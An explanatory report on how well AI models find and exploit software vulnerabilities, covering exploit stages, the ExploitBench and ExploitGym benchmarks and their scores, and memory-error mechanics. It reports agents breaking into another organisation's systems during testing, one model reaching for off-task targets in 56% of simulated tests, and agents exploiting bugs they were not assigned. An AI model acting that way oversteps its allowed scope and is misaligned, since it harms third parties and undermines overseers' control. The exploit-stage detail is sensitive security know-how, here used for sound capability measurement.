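# Which software vulnerabilities AI models can exploit: memory errors, race conditions and cryptographic protocol flaws

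## Vulnerabilities, exploits and what a ceiling would mean

A software vulnerability is a bug that lets someone make a program do what its security rules forbid, such as showing one customer's records to another or running a stranger's code. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, defines the term slightly more widely in *Vulnerability*, as any set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This can include a careless configuration or a bad design decision. For decades, finding vulnerabilities was slow work for a small number of experts. DARPA (2016), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, still described it as "effectively artisanal". Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good part of that work and can turn many of the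 flaws they find into working attacks. Their success depends a great deal on the kind of bug.

News reports often confuse vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits. Suppose a hotel safe's keypad expects six digits, and typing a seventh makes the display go dark. The fault is a vulnerability if it gives somebody a way around the rule that only the guest may open the safe. The seven digits are a proof of concept, because anyone can type them and see that something breaks, though the door stays shut. A burglar who studies the circuit might learn that extra digits spill into the memory where the safe keeps its code, and write an exploit, a longer string of digits that replaces the guest's code with another. Along the way, the burglar may have gained a more limited power, such as the ability to change one stored digit, which security researchers call an exploit primitive.

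A proof of concept is an input or program that triggers a bug, usually as a crash, without gaining control. An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to gain a forbidden power or, in CERT/CC's shorter wording, to "achieve some effect". *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach a bug, not whether an attacker could do any harm with it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. An N-day has already been disclosed or patched, but it remains dangerous on every machine without the fix.

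### Three families of bug

Memory-safety bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Languages such as C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent out-of-bounds accesses, which fall outside the intended object, and use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses an object after releasing its memory. These bugs are useful to attackers because a program keeps its ordinary data close to the data that determines which instruction runs next, so a stray write can change what the program does.

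A race condition appears only when concurrent operations happen in an unlucky order. For example, two people withdraw money from the same bank account at the same moment, and both cash machines check the balance before either subtracts anything. The short interval between the check and the subtraction is the race window. The same input may work correctly thousands of times and fail once, so testing it once reveals little.

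Cryptographic flaws can be protocol flaws or implementation flaws. A protocol flaw is a weakness in the design of a message exchange that remains even if every program implements the design correctly. An implementation flaw is a mistake in the code that carries out a sound design, such as a signature check that accepts invalid signatures. Some cryptographic flaws are also memory errors. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that became public in 2014, was an out-of-bounds read.

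Public records contain far more memory errors than race conditions or cryptographic protocol flaws. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ranks them each year by how often they appear in those records and how severe they are. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, out-of-bounds writes rank fifth, use-after-free seventh and out-of-bounds reads eighth. No race condition or cryptographic weakness is among the 25. This may be partly because these bugs are rarer, but a ranking of recorded bugs also favours those that people know how to find.

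### How people found bugs before language models

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and keeping those that crash it or reach new code. It takes little effort and little understanding of the program. It works poorly when only a few unusual inputs get past the program's early checks.

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover parts of a program that rarely execute. But it also raises false alarms, because a suspicious line may be unreachable in practice. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the reports of many practical tools as overwhelming and say that people must put a lot of effort into verifying them.

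Symbolic execution runs a program on algebraic unknowns instead of a concrete input. Each branch adds a condition, such as "x is even" or "x is greater than 10", and a constraint solver looks for an input that satisfies all the conditions along a path. Every new branch can double the number of paths, and some operations, such as hash functions, produce conditions that solvers cannot handle in reasonable time.

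### Why automated search needs an oracle

A machine that tries thousands of candidates needs an oracle, an automatic check that identifies which ones worked. The most convenient oracle is a crash, because the operating system reports it regardless of what the program is for. Programmers can make crashes reveal more errors by using sanitizers, checks that a compiler inserts so that an otherwise silent memory error stops the program immediately.

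This convenience has steered research toward memory errors. When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic set a model to search open-source projects in February 2026, they chose memory corruption because it is relatively easy to validate, whereas a program keeps running after a logic error. A crash is still a rough signal, so careful testers refine it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a bug as triggered only if the input makes the unpatched version of a program fail but not the patched one.

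A broken secrecy guarantee gives no such signal. A server that sends a private record to the wrong customer appears to run normally. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) discusses a flaw in telnetd, a remote-login program, that let outsiders skip the password check and take full control of the machine. More than 212,000 devices on the internet were vulnerable. The flaw involved no memory error, so fuzzing with memory sanitizers could not detect it. Most automated testing has the same limitation. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) compared twelve systems that learn from feedback and found that only two had an oracle specific to security. The other ten relied on general signs such as crashes, newly reached code or successful compilation.

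People can build an oracle for secrecy by planting the secret themselves. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organisers of a 2016 hacking contest for machines did this. They placed a page of random data at a fixed address in each program and changed the data every time the program started. A contestant proved a leak by returning four consecutive bytes from that page. To prove code execution, a contestant had to crash the program with values agreed beforehand in two of the processor's registers.

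Oracles take more work to build for flaws in the rules of a business application, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) derives each oracle in its benchmark from a written specification of who is acting, which object is protected, what condition should hold and what effect would violate it. It then checks that the oracle triggers on the vulnerable version but not on the patched one. This method requires a written statement of what the program must never do, which most software lacks.

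### From solvers to language models

In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon University built what they called the first end-to-end system for automatic exploit generation. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, turned the task into logic. They looked for an input x that makes two conditions true together:

Bug(x) ∧ Exploit(x)

The first condition holds when x makes the program do something unsafe, such as write past the end of an array. The second holds when that unsafe act also gives the attacker control. An example in the paper shows why the second is necessary. Copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte array is a bug, but a compiler would typically set aside 16 bytes for that array, so the two extra bytes land in unused space and do no harm.

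The system used symbolic execution on the source code to find a path to a bug, skipping irrelevant inputs, such as those too short to overflow any array, to limit the number of paths. It ran the compiled program on an input that triggered the bug to determine the memory layout. It then combined the conditions for reaching the bug with those for taking control, used a solver to find an input that met them all, and ran the result to see whether it worked. Across 14 open-source projects, the system produced 16 exploits, two of them for unknown vulnerabilities. KLEE, the leading symbolic-execution tool of the time, found only one of the bugs that the system exploited. Defences common at the time were out of scope, and the system needed the source code. Sean Heelan had combined the same two kinds of condition in a 2009 master's thesis. In the notes to his later doctoral work, *Greybox Automatic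 Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, he judges that the method works where there are few protections but is not a realistic way to generate exploits in general.

The Carnegie Mellon group next built Mayhem, which needed only the compiled program. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, their article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a trial on 1,168 programs from the Debian operating system. Thirteen minutes of crude fuzzing produced 756 crashes from 52 distinct bugs. The researchers examined the bugs by hand and judged that five could allow a takeover. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of the five, each in 28 seconds or less. It still could not handle large programs with bugs deep inside them.

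In August 2016 Mayhem won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines spent more than eight hours attacking and repairing unfamiliar programs. The prize was two million dollars and a place in a tournament against human teams, where, according to DARPA, programme manager Mike Walker thought any finish but last "would be shocking". Chris Eagle, one of the organisers, wrote on a mailing list in April 2017 that the machines had proved vulnerabilities in 20 of 82 sets of programs. Most were overflows on the stack, the simplest region of memory to attack. In his opinion, only one proof involved genuine corruption of the heap, where programs keep objects of varying size and lifetime. The heap designs were new to every contestant, so the count is a somewhat harsh measure of the machines' ability. Even so, the approach was narrow. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,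 notes that exploits for memory bugs often depend on a program's memory layout and on defences that do not appear in its source code. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier exploit generators often assumed one class of overflow, a fixed form of exploit, or a target with its defences off.

According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, Google's Big Sleep, a system built on a language model, found a memory error in the SQLite database in autumn 2024 that existing fuzzing had missed, and in May 2025 Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1:50. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA held a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that used language models. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) studies the contest.

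These systems increasingly work as agents that run tools, read the output and try again. Chen and colleagues explain that this helps with conditions no existing solver can handle, such as "a class with certain properties". The model does not need to solve them, because it was trained on billions of lines of real code and can write a call the way a programmer would, then correct it using the error message. It can also report a bug that does not exist, so, like a fuzzer, it needs an oracle to check its results.

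### What Rice's theorem rules out

No tool can find every bug in every program, because no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published this result in 1953. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P in isolation and then, if P ever finishes, writes outside an array. The second program commits this error exactly when P finishes, so a perfect bug finder could tell whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

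CSET rightly adds that this limit also applies when the tool is an AI model. It applies to human experts too, but it still allows many bugs to be found. The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer about all programs, whereas showing that a particular bug exists takes only one input and one run. A tool can be right whenever it reports an exploit and still miss others, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers said of Mayhem. Mayhem's failure on the fifth Debian bug in their trial shows what can stop such tools in practice. A single condition overwhelmed its solver. The condition was unnecessary, and once the researchers deleted it, the exploit took less than five seconds.

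### Where a ceiling could lie

Theory does not settle which bugs a model can exploit, so people have to measure it. A ceiling is a point where success stops rising even with a better model, more time and more money. Evidence of a ceiling therefore has to come from a series of scores that levels off, not from one low score. Cheng and colleagues expected the amount that models could steal in simulated attacks on programs that hold cryptocurrency to level off, but by May 2026 it had not. A search can stall at four points, and each would need a different explanation.

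The bug may go unnoticed. Heartbleed was in widely used software for nearly two and a half years before anyone reported it. Protocol flaws are likely to be missed because nothing visibly goes wrong when the program runs.

A searcher may also notice a bug but be unable to trigger it. Chen and colleagues describe a flaw in a Java library that a caller can reach only by assembling the right objects, with 13 candidate classes for one part and 12 for another. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made two mistakes when it tried this and corrected one after receiving the error message. With a race condition, even the right input may do nothing unless the timing is also right.

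The gap researchers have measured most directly is the one between triggering a bug and exploiting it. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) ask whether there is a systematic boundary between the two; Brumley also co-authored the 2011 system. In the tests of Wijayadi and colleagues, the best agent triggered the target bug in 88% of tasks and completed an exploit in 20%. That difference reflects both the agent's limits and the bugs themselves, because some bugs can't be exploited. Shakevsky and colleagues give an out-of-bounds read of a single byte as an example of a bug that is hard to exploit on its own. A failure is evidence of a ceiling on the model only if some person or machine could have exploited the bug.

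Finally, an exploit may be possible but too expensive for anyone to pursue. How much is too much depends on the target and who is paying. Shakevsky and colleagues cite Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system, which took about a thousand runs of its Claude Mythos model and cost $20,000. A government could easily afford that, but a volunteer project might not be able to. Anthropic also hired security experts to check the findings by hand, and cheaper computing does not reduce their fees.

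## How a bug becomes a working exploit, and how models are tested on it

Turning a bug into an exploit takes several stages, and a model that is good at the early ones can still fail at the later ones. The stages below are typical of memory errors in large programs. A simpler flaw, such as a login check that anyone can skip, may need only the first two.

### From the faulty line to chosen code

The model first needs an input that gets past the program's earlier checks and runs the faulty code. In an image library, that may mean setting a few bytes in a file. The route is less direct in a browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the scripts on web pages. The model can only write a script, and the bug may be in a compiler that the engine starts after the script has called the same function many times. A coverage tool gives good feedback at this stage by listing the lines that ran.

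Running the faulty line often does nothing unusual, so the model must also find the length, order of events or internal state that triggers the bug. A crash or a sanitizer report confirms that the bug was triggered, but some bugs produce neither. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, translates frequently used code into machine instructions while a page runs. According to *ExploitBench*, mistakes in this translation rarely cause a crash, because the compiler just produces the wrong instructions. Sanitizers also miss these mistakes.

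To turn a crash into an exploit primitive, the model has to control what the bug corrupts. It must work out which object lies next to the damaged one, which bytes the bug can change and what the program will later do with those bytes. It may need to make the program create and release objects in a particular order so that a useful one ends up where the bug can reach it. Most failed attempts just crash again, and the model has to use a debugger to see how close it came. In V8, the usual early primitives are the abilities to learn an object's address and to make the engine treat chosen bytes as an object.

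Some programs also have a sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after corrupting memory. V8's sandbox surrounds the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, so an attacker who can write anywhere inside it still cannot directly reach the rest of the browser. The model has to find a way to escape the sandbox. It also has to find where code and data are in memory, because operating systems place them at random addresses. Escape attempts usually give little feedback until one works.

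Once the model can read and write memory freely, it can change a value that determines which instruction the processor runs next, and so run its own code. The result is easy to check, because the program then does something it otherwise could not, such as printing a secret file.

In the last stage, the model has to run the exploit repeatedly and make it reliable, since an attacker may get only one attempt. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 bug for which every public exploit worked only some of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It used a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the two researchers behind ExploitBench, had discussed with someone who had written an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex.

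An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much work can separate the first stage from the last. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received a five-line proof-of-concept script for a bug in one of V8's compilers. The script crashed only a debug build, a version of V8 with extra internal checks, while the ordinary build printed a harmless error. The model found that the fault depended on the kind of object in the script and chose another kind, which made the compiled code read past the object's end. It arranged memory so that these reads revealed useful addresses, forged an object that let it read anywhere in the process, and redirected a function call to run a program that printed the secret. The researchers had turned off address randomisation and V8's sandbox for this test. With these defences on, GPT-5.4 could not run code.

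### ExploitBench: 41 bugs in V8

ExploitBench, published in May 2026, records 16 separate capabilities to show where on this path a model gets stuck, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do. It uses 41 patched bugs in V8, an engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact code format for demanding web applications. These bugs are hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for each one.

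The model receives V8's source code, a short description of the bug, and the patch that fixed it, but no proof of concept. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool call. In the main test, every model uses the same simple harness, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. V8's sandbox stays on. Each model gets three runs per bug, and the benchmark counts every capability the model shows in at least one run.

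The 16 capabilities fall into five tiers, from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and a program checks all of them with no human or AI judge. For tier 5, a coverage tool confirms that the patched code ran. For tier 4, the grader runs the vulnerable and fixed versions of V8 and looks for a crash, a sanitizer report or another difference in how they exit. For tiers 3 and 2, it sets a challenge. To test whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the grader hides a random number there and gives the model's code the address. The code passes if it returns the number. Tier 1 has two checks. The model must first send the processor to a random address that it learns only while its code is running, and then change the name of V8's main thread to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

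The grader repeats these checks three times, moving objects to new memory addresses each time, and gives credit only if the code passes every time. A model therefore can't earn credit by finding an address once and copying it into its answer. In the main test, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit that way. An exploit that works only occasionally also gets no credit.

The table shows how many of the 41 bugs four of the nine models took to each stage in the main test.

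| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: reach the patched code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Tier 4: trigger the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Tier 3: gain primitives inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Tier 2: learn addresses or access memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: redirect the processor | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tier 1: run chosen code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

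All nine models triggered at least five of the bugs, but only Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, ran code of its choosing in the main test. In a second set of runs, the harness sent reminders, such as a warning when a model had used three quarters of its turns, and Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 bugs. Across both sets, Cheng and colleagues count 21 of 41 bugs. The reminders raised GPT-5.5 from 13 bugs to 22 at tier 3 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, so the harness can change a score considerably. GPT-5.5 also reached code execution on one bug with OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

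The edge of the sandbox was a clear boundary for the eight public models. The benchmark's researchers attribute this to the models' reasoning rather than to the turn limit, because failed runs did not cluster at 300 turns. Mythos Preview succeeded under the same limit, which shows that the tasks were possible, but its runs cost an average of $204 each, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

The kind of bug mainly affected the weaker models' results. They did best on type confusions in WebAssembly, in which V8 treats an object of one type as another. WebAssembly has few type rules, and the relevant code is close together. Compiler bugs were harder because they depend on the order of several optimisation steps and on when V8 compiles a function. Mythos Preview's 18 successes included six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs in the compiler group and nine from a set of older bugs. This small sample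 suggests that compiler bugs were hard for most models but still possible to exploit.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra scored 100% on the 41 tasks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The score is the average share of 16 capabilities that a model shows over five attempts at each bug. Code execution counts as all 16, so a perfect score means that Astra achieved code execution on every task. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. Those two figures include partial credit, so they should not be compared with Mythos Preview's 21 of 41, or 51%.

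### ExploitGym: 898 bugs in three kinds of software

ExploitGym, which also came out in May 2026, covers many more programs than ExploitBench, which covers one in depth. Wang and colleagues collected 898 patched bugs: 520 in ordinary user programs and libraries from 161 projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each task starts later than in ExploitBench, because the model already has an input that triggers the bug. It also has the source code, the compiled program and a description, but not the patch.

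The model must retrieve a secret string, or flag, that can be reached only through unauthorised code execution. The success counts leave out flags that a model obtained through a bug other than the one being tested. A second AI agent reads the record of each attempt to decide which bug the model used. The researchers tested two such judges on 58 attempts that human experts had already classified. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

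In the baseline, each model had two hours and one attempt per task, with the standard defences off. Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended bugs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released earlier the same year, exploited 15. User programs were the easiest target. Mythos Preview exploited 107 bugs in them, compared with 38 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, where it exploited 22. When the researchers turned the defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157.

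The two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also captured 69 and 90 flags, respectively, through bugs other than the ones they were given. Usually the model came across a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. In a few cases it decided that the given bug was not exploitable, then searched the source code or ran a fuzzer to find another. These would count as successes for an attacker, so the official score, which excludes them, understates what the models could do to the programs.

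With the time limit extended to six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, though this result covers only one model in one harness. Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour, with no clear plateau, so its two-hour score reflects the length of the test as well as its skill.

Other low scores came mainly from models giving up, refusing tasks or being blocked, rather than from the difficulty of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven bugs, fewer than its predecessor, and spent an average of 14 minutes on each task. According to the records, it often gave up early after judging a bug unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools. The published scores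 come from special access programmes without those filters.

Nobody knows how many of the 898 bugs are exploitable, because most have no known exploit. A score of 100% may therefore be impossible. Across all the experiments, models exploited 239 of the bugs, so at least that many are exploitable.

### Why the later scores do not form one series

Later ExploitGym scores are much higher, but they come from an updated version of the test. The version OpenAI used for Astra has 869 tasks: 502 in user programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. It keeps the model offline throughout. OpenAI capped the number of tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but set no time limit. Astra exploited 42.4% of the intended bugs, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 30.3%.

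In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra adapted for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports OpenAI's scores of 48.5% for the new model and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but does not give the task set, time limit or harness for either score.

| Model | ExploitGym score | Tasks | Limit | Harness | Source |
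|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% (15) | 898 | 2 hours | Claude Code | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% (120) | 898 | 2 hours | Codex | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% (157) | 898 | 2 hours | Claude Code | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 869 | Tokens only | OpenAI's research environment or API | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 869 | Tokens only | OpenAI's research environment or API | OpenAI |
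| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 32.1% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bot Mutiny |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Bot Mutiny |

Mythos Preview can reasonably be compared with Opus 4.6, and Astra with Sol, because in each pair the same organisation tested both models under nearly the same conditions. The rise from 32.1% to 48.5% probably also reflects a better model, since OpenAI reported the two figures side by side. The gap between Mythos Preview's 17.5% and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is not a reliable measure of progress, because part of it may come from extra time, a different set of tasks or a better harness.

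OpenAI's own figures show how much test conditions can affect a model's score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had beaten its predecessor on ExploitGym, yet in November GPT-5.6-Cyber scored only 32.1%. OpenAI most likely changed the test between the two announcements.

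OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discloses that agents working on ExploitGym had broken into another organisation's systems, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. The risk of such break-ins was a serious reason for keeping the models offline. OpenAI then simulated the incident, placing tempting targets around the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. An agent that attacks the test's infrastructure may obtain a flag without exploiting any of the intended software, which is another reason to check how it got the flag.

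### Why a crash overstates the ability to exploit

Many older benchmarks only require the model to trigger a bug. CyberGym, one of the best known, has 1,507 bugs from 188 projects. The model receives a program's source code and a description of a bug, and must write a proof-of-concept input. The model succeeds if this input sets off a sanitizer in the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*). Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, more than twice its ExploitGym score.

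CyberGym's 85.6% is valid for what the benchmark tests, but it isn't the share of bugs that a model can use in an attack, because a sanitizer reacts even to an invalid access that is useless to an attacker. ExploitGym takes many of its user-program bugs from CyberGym and had to rebuild the programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped every exploit at its first invalid access. In the rebuilt programs, the model still has to complete every stage from the third onward.

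Some of the gap between the two scores comes from differences in the bugs and test conditions. ExploitBench avoids that problem by tracking the same model on the same bugs. In its main test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 V8 bugs and Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24, but neither model ran code through any of them. Stronger models have narrowed the gap between triggering bugs and exploiting them. In a separate OpenAI test on Linux, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 bugs and exploited 948 of them, according to Bot Mutiny.

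Just triggering a bug can be hard. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEC-bench Pro* that CyberGym makes it too easy. CyberGym's programs come with fuzzing harnesses, small wrappers that feed bytes straight into one part of the code, so a model can succeed by changing bytes without understanding the whole program. Its descriptions may also name the faulty function. SEC-bench Pro uses 344 bugs in large systems: 103 in V8, 104 in Firefox's SpiderMonkey engine and 137 in the Linux kernel. The model has to reach each bug as an outsider would, by writing a script for the browser engine or a program that makes requests to the kernel. GPT-5.5 with Codex did best, triggering 58% of the bugs. GLM-5, a model with openly available weights, triggered 13 bugs.

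Lee and colleagues also criticise the usual way of grading a proof of concept, which compares how its input affects the vulnerable and patched versions. If a model finds a second route to the same bug that the original patch did not block, its input crashes both versions and the grader rejects a valid answer. SEC-bench Pro runs each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and a language model then judges whether the evidence points to the target bug. In the researchers' check, 99.1% of the answers that this judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of all correct answers.

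When OpenAI tested Astra on an earlier set of 183 browser-engine bugs, the benchmark's public grader could not always trace a crash to the right source file, which artificially limited the scores. OpenAI added another agent to examine the model's work and test whether repairing the target file stopped the crash. Astra then scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%. A faulty grader can make scores level off while models keep improving, so anyone looking for the limit of the models' ability has to rule out this kind of error first.

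### Memorised bugs and newer tests

All these benchmarks use public bugs, often with a patch and discussion online and sometimes a complete exploit. A model may have seen these in training, so a high score could reflect recall. Recall would help an attacker against unpatched machines, but the score would be weak evidence that the model can exploit bugs nobody has described.

Randomising memory layouts stops a model from reusing an address from an old article, but not from reusing the method. ExploitBench reports that models recalled general techniques for a type of bug, much as human experts do, and does not claim to have ruled out recall of whole solutions.

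Astra's perfect score includes a clear case of recall. On one task, Astra failed to build an exploit from the bug it was given. It then recalled another published bug in the same version of V8 and used that to run code. The result counted because ExploitBench checks whether code ran, regardless of which bug was used. ExploitGym's judge would have excluded it. OpenAI warns that exposure to old bugs may have inflated the score.

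To test Astra on unfamiliar bugs, OpenAI collected 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. The targets were V8 and official Chrome releases for Linux. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the maintainers.

Memorization alone does not explain the fall from 100% to 39.0%, because the two tests are scored differently. The new test measures how often a model runs code of its choice, while the old one gives partial credit and takes the best of five attempts. The new bugs may also be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may not allow code execution. The new score does show that Astra can exploit a substantial share of recent V8 bugs without having studied their published solutions.

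Sol scored 5.5% under ExploitBench's limit of 300 turns, and OpenAI calls the figure an artefact of that limit. At similar settings, but with fewer runs hitting a limit, the model scored 11.5%. The turn limit had not seemed to matter much for the public models in May, but by September it was lowering a stronger model's score.

Cheng and colleagues also used recent cases in their simulated attacks on cryptocurrency programs, or smart contracts. They chose 12 attacks that became public after the training data of every tested model ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts within eight attempts each, and it took a simulated $35 million. Smart contracts are very different from V8. Real attackers had also already exploited every contract, so the test does not measure how often a model would succeed on a contract that may not be exploitable.

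ExploitGym also includes a case in which GPT-5.4 could not have memorised the answer. The model turned a V8 bug from a harmless error into code execution, and that bug was first reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. This is a single case, with defences off. Zero-days avoid the memorisation problem altogether, and some of Astra's 86 successes on the 226 challenges of FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, relied on them.

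## Memory errors: out-of-bounds access and use-after-free

Most of the bugs in ExploitGym are memory errors, but its scores do not separate successes on out-of-bounds accesses from those on use-after-free bugs. Use-after-free bugs are usually harder to reason about, and many models failed to exploit them up to early 2026. Since then, the strongest models have exploited several, including some in the Linux kernel with its defences enabled.

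### How a program allocates, uses and frees memory

A program keeps short-lived data on the stack, where each function gets space when it starts and gives it up when it returns. Objects that have to last longer usually go on the heap. To create one, the program requests the number of bytes it needs from the allocator, the code that tracks unused heap memory. The allocator returns the address of a suitable slot, and the program stores this address in a variable called a pointer, which it uses to read and change the object. When the program no longer needs the object, it frees the slot, and the allocator can give the same memory to something else.

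In C and C++, freeing a block of memory does not change the pointers that still contain its address, so code can keep using them.

Allocators often group objects by size. The Linux kernel's default allocator rounds each request up to a standard size and takes a slot from a page, a 4,096-byte block of memory that it has divided into equal slots (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). Two unrelated objects can therefore be next to each other in memory, and the allocator can reuse a slot for a completely different object after the old one is freed.

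### Writing past the end of an object

Suppose a photo-sharing program stores each caption in a slot with room for 16 letters, and the next slot holds a user record that begins with the word "guest". The programmer forgot to limit caption length. If a user enters a 21-letter caption ending in "admin", the first 16 letters fill the slot and the last five overwrite "guest" with "admin".

| Moment | Slot 1: caption | Slot 2: user record |
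|---|---|---|
| Before the write | Empty, with room for 16 letters | Role: guest |
| After the write | The first 16 letters | Role: admin |

The five letters that did not fit have replaced the role in the neighbouring record. If different data had been there, the same caption might have done no harm, or it might have made the program crash much later, when other code used the damaged object. An out-of-bounds read leaves the neighbouring data intact but reveals its contents, which may include a password or an address that an attacker needs.

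To spot an out-of-bounds access, a person or a model has to compare the position being accessed with the size of the buffer. This can be difficult if either number comes from a long calculation.

### Using an object after freeing it

Now suppose that the program lets users edit their captions, and that it keeps a pointer to the caption while the editor is open.

| Event | What the slot holds | What the editor's code expects |
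|---|---|---|
| A user opens the editor | Caption | Caption |
| The user deletes the photo, and the program frees the slot | Nothing in use | Caption |
| Someone else signs up, and the allocator reuses the slot | User record, role: guest | Caption |
| The first user saves the word "admin" | User record, role: admin | Caption |

In this example, the program freed the caption while the editor still had a pointer to it. Checking lengths would not help, because every write stays inside its slot. Memory tagging, a feature of some processors, can catch many such mistakes by making outdated pointers stop working.

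In real software, the code that allocates an object, the code that frees it and the code that wrongly uses it again may be far apart. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*, an entry in the company's list of disclosed bugs, describes an example in the FreeBSD operating system. A terminal and its login session keep pointers to each other. When the session gives up the terminal, one function clears the session's pointer to the terminal but not the terminal's pointer to the session. Other code later frees the session. If someone then closes the terminal, other functions follow the old pointer into freed memory, which could let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. To see the problem, a reader has to know what all of these functions do and in what order they can run.

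*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested how well agents could reproduce patched Linux kernel bugs and found use-after-free bugs harder than out-of-bounds bugs, even when no race condition was involved. It explains that reproducing an out-of-bounds access mainly requires tracking an object's values and limits, while reproducing a use-after-free requires working out how long the object lives across different parts of a running system.

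### The heap-layout problem

Exploiting either error on the heap usually means getting the right object into the right place. An out-of-bounds write needs a useful object where the write will land, while a use-after-free needs one in the freed slot before the program uses the old pointer again. The attacker normally can't choose addresses or see the heap's layout, and can only make the program create and free objects in an order that leads the allocator to place them as needed.

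In a use-after-free, the replacement must also come from the same group of slots as the freed object, which often means it must be about the same size. The bytes the attacker controls must line up with the fields the old code will read. If the old code reads a meaningless number where it needs an address, the program will probably crash, and the attacker may learn little from the crash about what to try next.

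This is harder in the kernel because all programs on the machine share its heap. Wang and colleagues point out that other programs can disturb an arrangement while the attacker is preparing it. A new kernel version or a changed setting may also require a different plan.

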